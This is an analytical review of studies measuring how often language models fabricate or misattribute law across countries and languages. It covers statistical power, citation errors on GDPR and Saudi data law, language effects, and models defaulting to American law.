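$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

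and the 5% threshold is 3.84. GPT-4o made 15 more errors for London than for Los Angeles, so b − c is 15. If it got 25 problems wrong only in London and 10 only in Los Angeles, the value is 225/35, or 6.4. If the errors in the two cities overlapped no more than chance would produce, about 51 problems would have different outcomes and the value would be 4.4. The published totals don't reveal the overlap, but the answer-by-answer marks would.

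Ovcharov (2026), in *Multi-Legal-Bench*, used McNemar's test to compare models on the same court decisions, with a correction for making many comparisons. The best model reliably beat every other in only two of twelve sets of decisions. A ranking of 20 countries by error rate will probably have a similar problem, because countries with adjacent ranks will often have error rates too close to tell apart.

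### How many questions would be enough?

For two separate sets of questions, the number needed in each place is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the true error rates. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For rates of 45% and 55%, n is about 390. A gap of five points around 50% needs nearly 1,600 questions per place, while 100 questions are enough only for a gap of about 20 points.

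The 100 questions Curran and colleagues asked each model were therefore too few to reliably distinguish differences of the size they found between some of the cities from chance. The lack of a statistically significant difference for GPT-4o at the 5% level is not evidence that it knew the law of all three cities equally well.

Matching can reduce the number of questions needed. If the outcome differs between two places on only 30% of the problems, about 235 matched problems are enough to detect a ten-point gap. At lower error rates, distinguishing 5% from 10% with separate questions takes about 430 questions in each place. A small legal aid body may struggle to mark that many answers, and might do better to look only for large gaps.

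### The same problem may not be equally hard everywhere

The problems came from a forum whose users are mostly American. A post with "DMV" removed still describes a problem an American had, and American web pages may discuss such problems more than British or Australian pages do. This could give Los Angeles an advantage unrelated to how well the models know Californian law in general. Taking a third of the problems from each place's own forums would reduce this advantage.

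Ovcharov's test shows that a seemingly identical task can give a misleading comparison between countries. Models had to name the form of a court decision, such as a judgment or an order, from its text. Seven of the models scored 99% to 100% on Dutch decisions and 67% to 74% on Polish ones. But the Dutch task had two possible answers, while the Polish one had three. The gap also came partly from the documents, because the Dutch ones often contained the answer. A simple keyword search, with no AI model, got 96% of the Dutch decisions right. When Ovcharov hid the giveaway words, one model's Dutch score fell from 100% to 52%.

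The law on the same everyday problem can be easier to summarise in one place than in another, however much training text each place has. For example, one place may have a fixed 21-day limit for returning a deposit, which is easier to summarise than a rule elsewhere that leaves the matter to an adjudicator's judgement.

### Federal and state law in Sydney

Comparing results within Sydney avoids some of these difficulties. Australian employment law is mostly federal, so the same statute applies in Sydney and Perth, while each state makes its own tenancy law. Of the 33 answers that cited the federal Fair Work Act, 39% contained a hallucination, compared with all 32 answers that cited the New South Wales Residential Tenancies Act.

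Curran and colleagues take this as evidence that models do worse on the law of smaller jurisdictions. Federal law governs about 27 million people and New South Wales law about 8 million, so there is probably more text about the Fair Work Act. The results for other subjects point the same way. The error rate for Sydney was 56% on family law, which is mostly federal, and 68% on crime and traffic, which are mostly state matters.

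But tenancy questions may be harder than employment questions. The other cities allow a rough check, because in each one the same level of government makes the laws that cover most questions on both subjects. Each rate below is based on 75 answers.

| | Employment | Housing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 43% | 55% | 12 points |
| London | 48% | 61% | 13 points |
| Sydney | 41% | 79% | 37 points |

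(These are the study's stated rates. In its table of counts by legal issue, the columns for minor and major errors appear to be swapped, because the "minor" column for Los Angeles adds up to 72, the total given elsewhere for major errors.)

Answers about housing were about 12 or 13 points worse than answers about employment in Los Angeles and London. Subject matter might therefore explain about a third of Sydney's 37-point difference, leaving about 25 points for causes particular to Sydney. One could be scarce text about New South Wales tenancy law, but recent amendments could also be responsible, as could confusion with other states, several of which have their own Residential Tenancies Act. The estimate is rough because each group of 75 answers comes from only 25 problems.

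The 100% figure needs similar caution. All 32 answers contained errors, but three models answered the same problems, so the answers may cover as few as 11 problems. The figure also includes minor errors. It is good evidence that these models could not reliably cite this statute, but not that they would do as badly with every state statute.

### Population is a poor explanation

Curran and colleagues suggest that population might be a proxy for the amount of training text, and compare California's 39 million people with New South Wales's 8 million. The London results don't fit this explanation. England has more than 57 million people, and many of the statutes that apply in London also cover Wales or Scotland. If population determined the error rate, the rate should have been lower for London than for Los Angeles, but it was higher with all three models.

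Employment law fits even less well with the idea that models make more errors about places with smaller populations. The error rate was lowest for Sydney, higher for Los Angeles and highest for London, and the populations under the relevant laws rise in the same order, from about 27 million in Australia to 39 million in California and more than 65 million in Great Britain. The three rates are close enough that their order could be due to chance, so they aren't evidence that larger populations cause errors. But they do show that the overall gap between the cities is not a general effect of having fewer people.

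A measure of published text could fit better, because California's law gets attention from publishers, law firms and law schools across the United States. Nobody can check this for the three models, because their developers have not disclosed the training text.

American states allow a larger test of whether population matters, since they share a language and a federal legal framework. Hariri and Ho built such a test from US Department of Labor lawyers' tables comparing the states' unemployment insurance laws. They put yes-or-no questions to GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, first closed-book and then with retrieval. The closed-book scores ranged from 0.32 for Louisiana to 0.59 for Mississippi, two neighbouring states with fewer than five million people each.

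These scores are hard to interpret. The models got 54% of the closed-book answers right, barely better than tossing a coin. The state scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of true "yes" cases it identifies. A model that answers yes to everything scores 0.67 in a state where half the correct answers are yes, and 0.46 where 30% are. Two states could therefore have quite different scores even if the model's answers had nothing to do with either state's law.

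The gain from retrieval is firmer evidence that population matters. Idaho's score rose by 0.30 when the models received the state's law, and California's by only 0.05. Across the states, the gain tended to be smaller where the population was larger, with a correlation of −0.40, or −0.58 without Texas, an outlier. This would be expected if the models had already learned more about the large states. But a state can also gain more because its statutes are easier to search or read. Hariri and Ho also do not report a correlation between population and the scores without retrieval.

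### Newer models and smaller places

The models in the three-city study are now two years old, so its error rates should not be applied to current models. *Right Number, Wrong State?* (Feng, 2026) lists several later tests that ask models matched questions, but none repeats the three-city method in a small country.

*CrossLex* comes closest in method. Yang and colleagues matched 55 legal issues across China, California and Germany by function instead of legal terms, and wrote neutral facts for each. On multiple-choice questions about one jurisdiction at a time, GPT-5.6 got 100% right for China and California and 99% for Germany. The gap was much larger for some weaker models. Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model, got 95% right for China, 90% for California and 57% for Germany.

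Models' performance may still differ between places despite the near-perfect scores. Yang and colleagues kept a question only if GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed on the answer and gave acceptable citations, and lawyers then approved it. This filter removes the questions on which strong models fail, and if it removed more for Germany than for China, the remaining questions would hide the difference. All three jurisdictions also have large bodies of published law. Even on the filtered questions, the models were much worse at citing the law than at choosing the answer. GPT-5.6 scored 60% for citations on the single-jurisdiction questions, on a measure that penalises both missing and wrong authorities.

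Questions with exact numerical answers still expose large gaps in current models' knowledge. In October 2026, Feng asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for three income limits in Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Feng used the same wording for all 50 states and the District of Columbia. The models answered closed-book, with reasoning switched off or restricted. They gave the right figure for pregnant women and infants in 48% to 68% of responses, but for parents in only 21% to 28%. Many wrong answers for parents were the state's own limit from an earlier year. Three questions per state are too few to show whether the models do worse on Wyoming than on California.

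*A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (2025) includes a larger set of matched questions. These are yes-or-no questions about housing law in American states and territories, with answers from a database that researchers compiled by looking up the law in each jurisdiction. The published results give overall scores for older, smaller models. GPT-4o mini answered about 48% correctly with no reference material and 72% with retrieved statutes.

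One of its two sets has 9,297 questions, or roughly 180 for each jurisdiction. That is about enough to detect a 15-point gap between two states with error rates near 50%. In practice, the gap would have to be larger, because the team turned each multiple-choice question into several yes-or-no questions whose answers are related. Comparing the ten least populous states, as a group, with the ten most populous could detect smaller gaps. This test would hold the language, the subject and much of the legal tradition constant while population varied widely. California, the largest state, has more than 60 times as many people as Wyoming, the smallest.

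## Separating the language of the question from the country of the law

Curran and colleagues chose Los Angeles, London and Sydney, which all publish their laws in English, to keep the comparison simple, though they suspected that the gaps would be larger for less-used languages. Many small countries legislate in a language of their own, so a model may fabricate their law because it knows little about it or because it handles questions in that language badly. The remedy depends on the cause, because users could avoid a pure language problem by asking in English.

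### Two laws, two languages

Researchers can separate these explanations with a two-by-two design, in which they ask a model about the laws of two countries in each of two languages. They measure the effect of language by comparing answers about the same country's law, and the effect of the law by comparing answers in the same language.

The invented fabrication rates below show three results that such a test could produce.

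| What affects the rate | Well-documented law, in English | Well-documented law, in the local language | Thinly covered law, in English | Thinly covered law, in the local language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the law | 5% | 5% | 60% | 60% |
| Only the language | 20% | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| The law, plus language where coverage is thin | 5% | 5% | 50% | 70% |

The bottom row contains an interaction, meaning that the effect of language depends on the law. Its size is the difference between two differences:

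$$(F_{\text{thin, local}} - F_{\text{thin, English}}) - (F_{\text{known, local}} - F_{\text{known, English}})$$

where F is the fabrication rate. Here it is (70 − 50) − (5 − 5), or 20 points. Averaging over the two laws would hide half of it, because the averages are 27.5% in English and 37.5% in the local language. Readers therefore need to see all four rates.

The questions must also name the country whose law applies. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) reports that models can use the language of a question as a clue to the user's country, so translating a question that names no country could also change which country's law the answer describes.

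### A test on Saudi and European data protection law

*Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (Alrajeh, 2026) applied this design to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law. Both laws cover consent, disclosure, data breaches, transfers abroad and penalties. The GDPR has 99 articles and the Saudi law has 43.

The test has 60 questions on each law, each in both Arabic and English. For each law, 24 direct questions ask which article governs a subject, such as the erasure of personal data. Another 18 ask whether a particular article governs a particular subject, and half of these pairings are false. The remaining 18 are trap questions about either a right that exists only in the other law or an invented rule, such as a fixed compensation of 500 euros.

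In July 2026, Alrajeh asked the questions of three models that anyone can use for free: Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched off, GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron-3-Super-120B. The models answered closed-book, and the prompt allowed them to reply that no such article existed or that they were unsure. Software compared the article numbers in their answers with an answer key. Article numbers are the same in both languages, so this marking should not favour either language.

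Alrajeh counted an answer as fabricated if it cited a wrong, nonexistent or repealed article, and counted agreement with a false pairing separately. The table shows the results as percentages of the answers collected.

| Model | Answers | Fabricated, GDPR | Fabricated, Saudi law | Direct questions correct, GDPR | Direct questions correct, Saudi law | All questions correct, English | All questions correct, Arabic |
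|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Super | 164 | 2% | 53% | 100% | 13% | 63% | 58% |
| GPT-OSS | 153 | 8% | 38% | 94% | 7% | 55% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55 | 0% | 42% | 100% | 40% | 76% | 65% |

The models answered 94% to 100% of the direct questions on the GDPR correctly, but fabricated 60% to 77% of their answers to direct questions on the Saudi law. The differences between languages were much smaller. Nemotron and Gemini did better in English, and GPT-OSS did better in Arabic. On the trap questions, the fabrication rate was 30% in English and 31% in Arabic.

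The models also failed to recognise the gaps in their knowledge of the Saudi law. On trap questions, where no article applied, they correctly said so in 89% of their answers about the GDPR but in only 50% of those about the Saudi law. On direct questions about the Saudi law, Gemini could have said that it was unsure, but it cited a wrong article whenever it did not give the right one. This is some of the best evidence from law for the second step of the scarcity hypothesis, in which a model that has not learned a rule answers anyway.

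### The wrong articles that the models cited

Of the 90 fabricated citations, 82 concerned the Saudi law. On questions that had an answer, 40% of the wrong citations were within three articles of the right one, and the most common error was to be off by one. Picking a wrong article at random would come that close about 14% of the time at most, so the models' citations seem to reflect roughly where subjects appear in the law. Smith and colleagues found similar near misses in academic references.

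The models also cited a few articles for many unrelated subjects. They wrongly cited Article 13, on the information organisations must give people, 12 times, and Article 7, on making a service conditional on consent, 10 times. These 22 citations make up about a quarter of the fabricated citations of the Saudi law.

The Saudi law leaves several deadlines to implementing regulations, including the 72 hours that an organisation has to report a data breach. When Alrajeh asked which article of the law itself set such a deadline, the models named an article in six of nine answers. A user who acted on such an answer might still meet the deadline, but a compliance document that cited the article would be wrong. With only nine answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 30% and 93%.

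Another trap was about Article 32, which an amendment had repealed. Two of the four answers described its contents as if it were still in force. Four answers are too few to estimate how often models make this error.

Article 20 of the GDPR gives people the right to move their data to another service, but Alrajeh's key treats the Saudi law as having no such right. In 15 answers to traps about this and similar European rights, no model attached the GDPR's article number to the Saudi law. When models fabricated, they chose numbers that fitted the Saudi law, and these fabrications are harder for a reader to spot. With only 15 answers, the true rate of copied numbers could still be as high as about 20%. A model may also import the idea of a European right without its number.

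False pairings caused fewer problems. The models accepted 19% of them and rejected 64%. They confirmed only 58% of the true pairings, so a model's denial that an article covers a subject is not reliable either.

### How strong is the evidence that language made no difference?

The gap between the two laws is far too large to be due to chance. The evidence about language is much weaker, partly because limits on free use let Alrajeh collect only 372 of the 720 planned answers. The questions ran in random order, so the missing answers are unlikely to have created the gap between the laws. But they leave most questions without both an Arabic and an English answer to compare directly. Gemini gave only 55 of its 240 planned answers, so with random ordering it probably answered only about six of the 120 questions in both languages.

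The three models together got about 62% of questions right in each language, calculated roughly from the published rates. If the answers are independent, the margin of error on the difference is about ten points either way. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that Arabic lowers overall accuracy by 20 points, but it does not rule out a drop of five.

Alrajeh also reports the effect of language only for both laws together. The models got nearly all the direct GDPR questions right, so language could make little difference there. If Arabic raised fabrication by 20 points on the Saudi law and not at all on the GDPR, as in the bottom row of the table of invented figures, the combined difference would be about ten points, at the edge of what the study could distinguish from chance. Publishing the rate for each law in each language would help, but with about 93 answers in each language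 on the Saudi law, the margin of error would still be around 14 points.

The cause of the gap between the laws is also uncertain. The GDPR is one of the most discussed laws in the world, and lawyers often refer to its rules by article number. Saudi Arabia issued its law in 2021 and amended it in 2023, so the models may have learned an earlier version. Comparing the wrong citations with the 2021 text would show how many were once correct. Only one researcher checked the answer key, and some traps depend on interpretation, such as whether a right to obtain a copy of one's data amounts to a right to move it.

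The laws themselves are also in different languages. The official text of the Saudi law is in Arabic, while the GDPR has official versions in English and other European languages but not in Arabic. The study shows that the models still did badly when asked in English, but it can't show whether they would have done as badly on a Saudi law written and discussed in English. Adding a thinly covered law in English, such as Barbados's Data Protection Act, would help to separate the effect of the law's language from the effect of thin coverage. If models fabricated as much for Barbados as for Saudi Arabia, the language of the law would be an unlikely cause.

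Some evidence from Korea suggests that the country whose law is tested affects models' scores, separately from the language of the question. *From KMMLU-Redux to KMMLU-Pro* (2025) compared models' scores on two sets of Korean-language questions, one from Korean professional exams and the other translated from an English test. The scores differed little for medicine, which is similar everywhere, but much more for law, where the translated questions concerned American rules. Some of the gap could be because one set was harder, since the two contained different questions.

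### The case that language does matter

Tests that ask the same questions in many languages usually find that models lose some accuracy outside English. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models that choose between given options and give each a probability. On matching questions in 14 languages, every model was most accurate in English. The average loss was 1.7 points in German, 4.1 in Arabic, 7.3 in Swahili and 7.8 in Tamil. It was larger on knowledge questions, at 13 points in Swahili and 20 in Tamil. None of the tasks tested a particular country's law.

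Alrajeh could have missed an effect as small as Arabic's four-point loss, because detecting a drop from 62% to 58% with separate questions would take about 2,350 questions in each language. Arabic is also a poor guide to small languages, since it has hundreds of millions of speakers and a great deal of text online.

The loss also depends on the model. In Tamil, the eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost about 14 to 18 points, while the other 17 lost about 3 to 6. A small loss in one model is therefore weak evidence that another model's loss will be small, even in the same language.

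Machine-translated tests can understate how much models' scores drop outside English. Du and colleagues gave models the same questions translated once by people and once by a language model. The models scored higher on the machine-translated version in all 23 comparisons, and clearly higher in 12. On a Tamil reading test, scores were 15.3 points lower than in English with the human translation and 6.2 points lower with the machine translation. Machine translations may stay closer to English wording, which would make them easier for the models. A legal aid body that uses a chatbot to translate an English test could therefore wrongly conclude that its clients can safely ask questions in their own language.

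The clearest evidence from law comes from Bangladesh. *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (Mahadi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested six small models on 199 multiple-choice questions from the country's 2022 and 2023 bar exams, in the original Bangla and in a machine translation into English. Each model answered each question four times, with the options in a different order each time, and got credit only if it chose the right option every time. Random guessing would get 0.4% of questions right.

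All six models did worse in Bangla than in English. Without any legal text in the prompt, they got 0.5% to 9.5% of the questions right in Bangla and 8.5% to 28.1% in English, with Qwen3.5-4B scoring highest in both languages. The strict scoring did not fully explain the gap. With passages of law from a search system and the options in a single order, the models still scored 7 to 19 percentage points lower in Bangla.

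The questions test the same law in both languages, so Bangladesh's law can't by itself explain the gap. But the exam covers acts that British colonial authorities drafted in English between 1860 and 1908, several of which also became law in India and Pakistan. Models may therefore have learned these acts mainly from English text. The official text of Saudi law, however, is in Arabic, and much of the commentary on it probably is too. An Arabic question might help a model recall what it learned from those sources even if it handles Arabic less well than English, and the two effects could cancel out.

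Two features of the Bangladeshi test limit what it shows about chatbots. The largest models tested had only about five billion parameters, and much larger ones may lose less accuracy in Bangla. The test was also multiple choice, with four options, so a wrong answer shows that a model did not know the law or misread the question. It does not show that the model would have invented a rule if it could have declined to answer.

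Results on Taiwanese exam questions suggest that opposite effects can cancel out. In *TW-LegalBench*, Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to translate 2,727 multiple-choice questions from 2024 into English and Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China. GPT-4o's average accuracy was similar in each version. But in English it did better on a law about officials' property declarations, which draws on American law, and worse on tax codes and other laws with local numerical thresholds.

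Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to legal terms with exact English equivalents. They did not test this plausible explanation, and some statutes probably had so few questions that their scores could have changed by chance. The translator also replaced some formal terms with everyday ones in Simplified Chinese. GPT-4o then did better on the law of estate and gift tax but worse on a land law whose specialised terms are hard to simplify. Part of an apparent language effect can therefore come from the translator's choice of words.

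### When the questions differ between languages

Some widely quoted gaps between languages come from tests that use different questions in each language. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (Ioannou, Shiamishis and colleagues, 2025) tested two versions of Gemini on law school exam questions in English and German. On multiple-choice questions, Gemini 1.5 Flash got 48% right in English and 40% in German. Its successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got 74% and 51%, so the gap grew from 8 points to 23.

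The questions come from *LEXam*, a collection of 340 exams from 116 courses. If courses taught in English deal more with international law and courses taught in German more with Swiss law, the gap would partly reflect the difference in subject. This may also be true of the open questions, on which Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 4.14 out of 5 in English and 3.62 in German. Another AI model marked these answers, and it may not be equally reliable in every language. *LEXam* (2025) compared AI marks with those of legal experts on 50 answers and found slightly lower agreement in German, though the effect of language was not statistically significant.

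Ioannou and colleagues also found that Gemini 1.5 Flash tended to do better in languages with grammar more like that of English. This trend depends partly on how they combined scores from different tests. They rescaled the scores on each test so that the best language got 1 and the worst got 0, however small the gap between them. The exam questions were only in English and German, so German, the worse of the two, got 0. On a test of unfair contract terms, Italian got 0 with 61% accuracy, while English, the best language, got 1 with 66%.

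Maltese did not fit the trend. Its grammar is the least like that of English among the languages compared, yet Gemini scored 3.79 out of 5 in Maltese and 3.77 in English when producing key phrases for judgments of the EU's top court. One possible reason is that the EU translates its laws and judgments into Maltese, so legal text may make up an unusually large part of the Maltese text online. But the model was given the text of each judgment, so this result is weak evidence of its closed-book knowledge and no evidence of its knowledge of Malta's own law.

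The strongest evidence against a link between language size and fabrication comes from general knowledge. Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, collected answers to 51,133 questions in 30 languages from 11 open models with up to nine billion parameters. They trained another model to flag tokens that conflicted with a Wikipedia article or that the article did not support, then corrected the count for the detector's errors:

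$$\text{estimated rate} = \frac{\text{flagged tokens} \times \text{precision}}{\text{recall} \times \text{all tokens}}$$

Precision is the share of flagged tokens that are errors, and recall is the share of errors that the detector flags. If the detector flags 100 of 1,000 tokens, with 60% precision and 50% recall, the estimated error rate is 12%.

The rate did not correlate with the number of Wikipedia articles in a language or with the language's share of a large web collection. It was lowest in Sindhi (5.8%), which has only about 18,000 Wikipedia articles, and highest in Hebrew (16.8%).

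This does not show that the models were equally reliable in every language. The questions came from each language's own Wikipedia, so the Sindhi questions differed from the Hebrew ones, and a smaller Wikipedia may have articles on easier subjects. The models also gave longer answers in languages they handled better, so someone who asks in a major language may receive more false statements per answer even if the rate per token is the same. For a legal test, the share of answers with a false statement is more useful than the share of false tokens, because one wrong deadline can ruin an otherwise correct answer.

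*A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (Thoresen and Smart, 2026), which compared English, Danish, German and Icelandic, instead found consistently higher hallucination rates in the languages with less text, especially Icelandic. The smallest of the five models tested, with 0.6 billion parameters, hallucinated at least once in up to 60% of its answers, with the highest rate in Icelandic. Larger models generally did better. Here too, the questions tested general knowledge and software detected the errors.

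Declining to answer can also make a model look safer in a language it knows badly. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey of research on rare data, describes a comparison in which Swahili and Yoruba had the lowest hallucination rates, probably because the models often replied "I don't know". Du and colleagues found one of the largest losses in Swahili, but their models had to choose an option, so both results can be true.

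### Small legal languages remain untested

No published test appears to measure whether models fabricate Maltese, Welsh, Icelandic or Estonian law when users ask in those languages. Existing tests in these languages mostly measure other skills. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that, as of October 2025, the leaderboard run by the Icelandic company Miðeind used six tests covering grammar, word forms, reading, reasoning and general knowledge. *MELABenchv1* (2025) combines 11 Maltese datasets to test how well models process the language. *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (Lillepalu and Alumäe, 2025) presents seven datasets built from original Estonian sources, which avoids the problems of translated questions. Its tasks include general and specialised knowledge, grammar and summarising.

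Translation into a small language could cause errors even if a model knew the law. *Towards English* (2026) tested a system that translates English legal text into Mizo, a language of north-eastern India. On a measure of overlap with a human translation, the system scored 34 on passages with abbreviations and 32 on passages with the names of statutes, both of which it could often copy, but only 20 on passages with legal terms. A tester who translates a question into a small language by machine could therefore change the legal concept in it, then record the model's answer as fabricated. A lawyer who speaks both languages should check the terms before the test.

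Places that publish the same law in several languages offer a better starting point. Wales makes its laws in Welsh and English, and Malta publishes its laws in Maltese and English. For Switzerland, *SwiLTra-Bench* (Niklaus, Merane and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 180,000 matching pairs of legal texts in the Swiss languages and English. It was built to test translation, but it could also supply questions about the same article in German, French, Italian and Romansh, the smallest of the four national languages. If a model cited the right article in German and a wrong one in Romansh, the content of Swiss law could not explain the difference. Adding a better-documented law in the same languages would show whether Romansh adds more errors when the law itself is thinly covered.

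## Detecting answers that apply another country's law

An answer that applies the wrong country's law can cite a real statute and summarise it accurately. Since October 2024, employers in Great Britain have had a duty to take reasonable steps to prevent sexual harassment of their workers. Northern Ireland is part of the United Kingdom but has its own employment law, and *Key differences in employment law in Northern Ireland and GB* (2025) lists this duty among the rules that do not apply there. If a chatbot tells a worker in Belfast that their employer has this duty, looking up the citation will not reveal the error.

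The tests described so far mostly avoid this problem by naming the place, but real users may leave it out. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* describes 77 conversations in which members of the British public discussed real legal problems with chatbots. The Law Gazette quotes one prompt in which the user asks for help with a disputed parking fine without naming a country.

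### Why a shared language adds to the risk

A question in Icelandic strongly suggests that the user lives in Iceland, but a question in English could come from the United States, Nigeria, Ireland or Barbados. Suppose 1,000 people ask in English about losing a job and name no country. Of these, 700 live in the United States, 150 in England, 10 in Northern Ireland and 140 elsewhere. A model that must pick one country will be right most often if it always picks the United States. It will then be right for 700 people but wrong for all 10 in Northern Ireland. A model that applied English law whenever it detected British spelling would do better on average, but it would still be wrong for the same 10 people. Average accuracy can therefore look acceptable even when the model is wrong for every user in a small place.

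A shared language also makes the error harder to notice, because neighbouring legal systems often use the same terms and similar statute names. Much of Northern Ireland's employment law resembles that of Great Britain. *Employment law*, from the CIPD, the British professional body for human resources, explains that the two diverge partly because ministers and the Northern Ireland Assembly often do not approve changes made in Great Britain. An answer based on British law could therefore be right about older rules but wrong about recent ones.

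Migrants face a different version of the problem. When someone who lives in Canada asks about Canadian tax in Chinese, the language of the question suggests the wrong country to the model.

### Which country do models assume?

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, measured which country models assume when a prompt doesn't name one. They wrote 60 short prompts on subjects such as income tax, overtime, unemployment insurance and patients' rights, and removed every country, agency and statute name. They gave the prompts in English and Chinese to seven models, four from American developers (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three from Chinese developers (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B).

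Each model answered every prompt under three conditions: with no added instructions, with an instruction to be helpful, direct and concise, and with an instruction to give only its single best answer. This produced 2,520 answers. One bilingual annotator recorded which country's rules each answer mainly described, without knowing which model had written it. A second person labelled 150 of the answers and agreed with the first on 83% of them (Cohen's kappa 0.78).

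The table combines the published results for all seven models. Each row gives percentages of 420 answers.

| Instruction and language | United States | China | Another single country or the EU | Several countries | General principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, English | 24% | 4% | 1% | 46% | 25% |
| None, Chinese | 1% | 51% | 0% | 12% | 35% |
| Concise, English | 25% | 1% | 1% | 28% | 45% |
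| Concise, Chinese | 1% | 45% | 0% | 10% | 44% |
| One answer only, English | 75% | 1% | 16% | 0% | 8% |
| One answer only, Chinese | 2% | 53% | 1% | 0% | 43% |

Without the instruction to give only one answer, most English answers compared countries or stayed general. With it, 74.5% used American rules. Only 16% used the rules of anywhere other than the United States or China, so very few can have used those of small English-speaking countries. Asking for concise answers had no such effect, which suggests that a developer can request short answers without making the model choose a country.

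For Chinese prompts, by contrast, about half of the answers used Chinese rules even when the models were free to compare countries, and the instruction to give one answer raised the share only slightly, to 53.3%. The developer's nationality does not explain this, because under that instruction the American models used Chinese rules for 59% of the Chinese prompts, compared with 46% for the Chinese models.

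Wang and Suresh suggest training text as one possible cause. Only about 8% of the training text for Meta's Llama 3 was in languages other than English, and Americans write a disproportionate share of the English web. But their test cannot separate its effects from those of later training or of hidden instructions that a provider adds for users of a particular language.

The rate also varied by model. Averaged over the three conditions, GPT-5.4 used American rules for 25% of the English prompts and Gemini 3 Flash for 54%.

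These figures show which country the models assumed, not whether they stated its law correctly. An answer in the first column could misstate American law, and an answer about Chinese law would be appropriate for a user in Shanghai. The prompts were also bare phrases, such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms", and a real user's question would usually contain more clues about the country.

The rate was lower in a broader test. *WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used questions that people had typed into chatbots in English about health, money, law and other sensitive subjects. Three models defaulted to an American perspective in 9% of answers without web search and 13% with it. The rate for legal questions could be much higher, because only about 8% of the questions in the hand-labelled collection concerned law, and many of the others, such as which foods are high in protein, have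 the same answer everywhere.

### Documented cases

Public and professional bodies have published more warnings about this problem than cases of it. Acas, which advises on workplace disputes in Great Britain, warns in *Using AI* that AI tools may refer to laws or cases from outside the UK. *Guidance on the use of AI tools to prepare material for submission* (2026), from Ireland's Workplace Relations Commission, says these tools are not designed for Irish employment law. It reports a case with irrelevant, misquoted and non-existent citations, but does not identify any of them as foreign law.

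The most detailed examples come from England. In 2023, Ryan and Hardie put six typical questions from a university law clinic to four chatbots (*ChatGPT, I Have a Legal Question?*). When they asked whether a woman who lost her job because of pregnancy could challenge it, GPT-4, Bing and Bard answered from American law. Bing suggested that she talk to an "attorney" and file a lawsuit. Their summary for general readers, *We asked ChatGPT for legal advice*, adds that the chatbots often did not say that an answer was based on American law.

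They then asked whether any English law covered the problem. GPT-4 now explained unfair dismissal, the three-month time limit and the need to contact Acas first, and got full marks for accuracy. Bing and Bard switched to English law but left out the time limit. On a question about a faulty washing machine, Bard recommended complaining to a "Consumer Protection Agency", which does not exist in the UK, and repeated the advice after the question about English law. Naming the country did not always fully correct the answer. These models are three years old, so the examples are better evidence of how the error works than of how often it happens now.

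A later test found a similar problem within the UK. Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* reports that the consumer group Which? put 40 everyday questions to six AI tools in September 2025. The tools often missed that rules can differ between parts of the UK, particularly on legal questions, though the article does not give a count. Which?'s *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice* reports that the researchers used a British internet address. Such an address can show that the user is in the UK, but may not show whether English or Scottish law applies.

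For Canada, CanadianSME's *AI Mistakes Accountants Are Fixing This Tax Season* quotes an accountant whose client wanted to use a tax plan from an AI tool. The client showed the accountant the prompt and the response, and the advice clearly concerned American tax rules. This is one anecdote in a trade magazine, but the accountant saw the original answer, so it is fairly certain that the error came from the tool.

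Without that evidence, it can be hard to tell where an AI tool's error came from, as a Scottish case shows. A landlord sued former tenants for £5,000 in rent arrears. Scottish Legal News' *Sheriff rejects AI-derived submissions in rent arrears claim by party litigant* reports that the landlord used information from AI to argue that the sheriff court, a local Scottish court, could hear the claim because the tenancy had ended. MFMac's *Artificial Intelligence in the Courtroom* (2026) explains that a Scottish statute gives such claims exclusively to a tribunal. English landlords can sue for arrears in the county court, so the AI tool may have drawn on English law, but it may equally have misread the Scottish statute or invented the argument.

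### Matching each conclusion to its country

A model may also know several countries' rules but attach them to the wrong countries. *CrossLex*, the test by Yang and colleagues on Chinese, Californian and German law, includes two tasks that help to detect this, along with questions about single jurisdictions. In one task, each option gives a conclusion for all three jurisdictions, and the model must pick the option in which all three are right. In the other, a matching task, the model must choose the correct conclusion for each jurisdiction from a pool.

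The table gives the closed-book results for four leading closed models. An answer to the matching task counts as correct only if all three assignments are right.

| Model | Single jurisdiction | Choosing a set of three | Matching | Citations when choosing a set | Citations when matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% | 99% | 87% | 52% | 52% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 98% | 100% | 72% | 50% | 48% |
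| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 98% | 44% | 39% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 99% | 41% | 50% | 24% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models can recognise plausible legal conclusions without reliably connecting them to the right legal system. Choosing a set is easier than matching because confidence in one country's conclusion is often enough to rule out several options.

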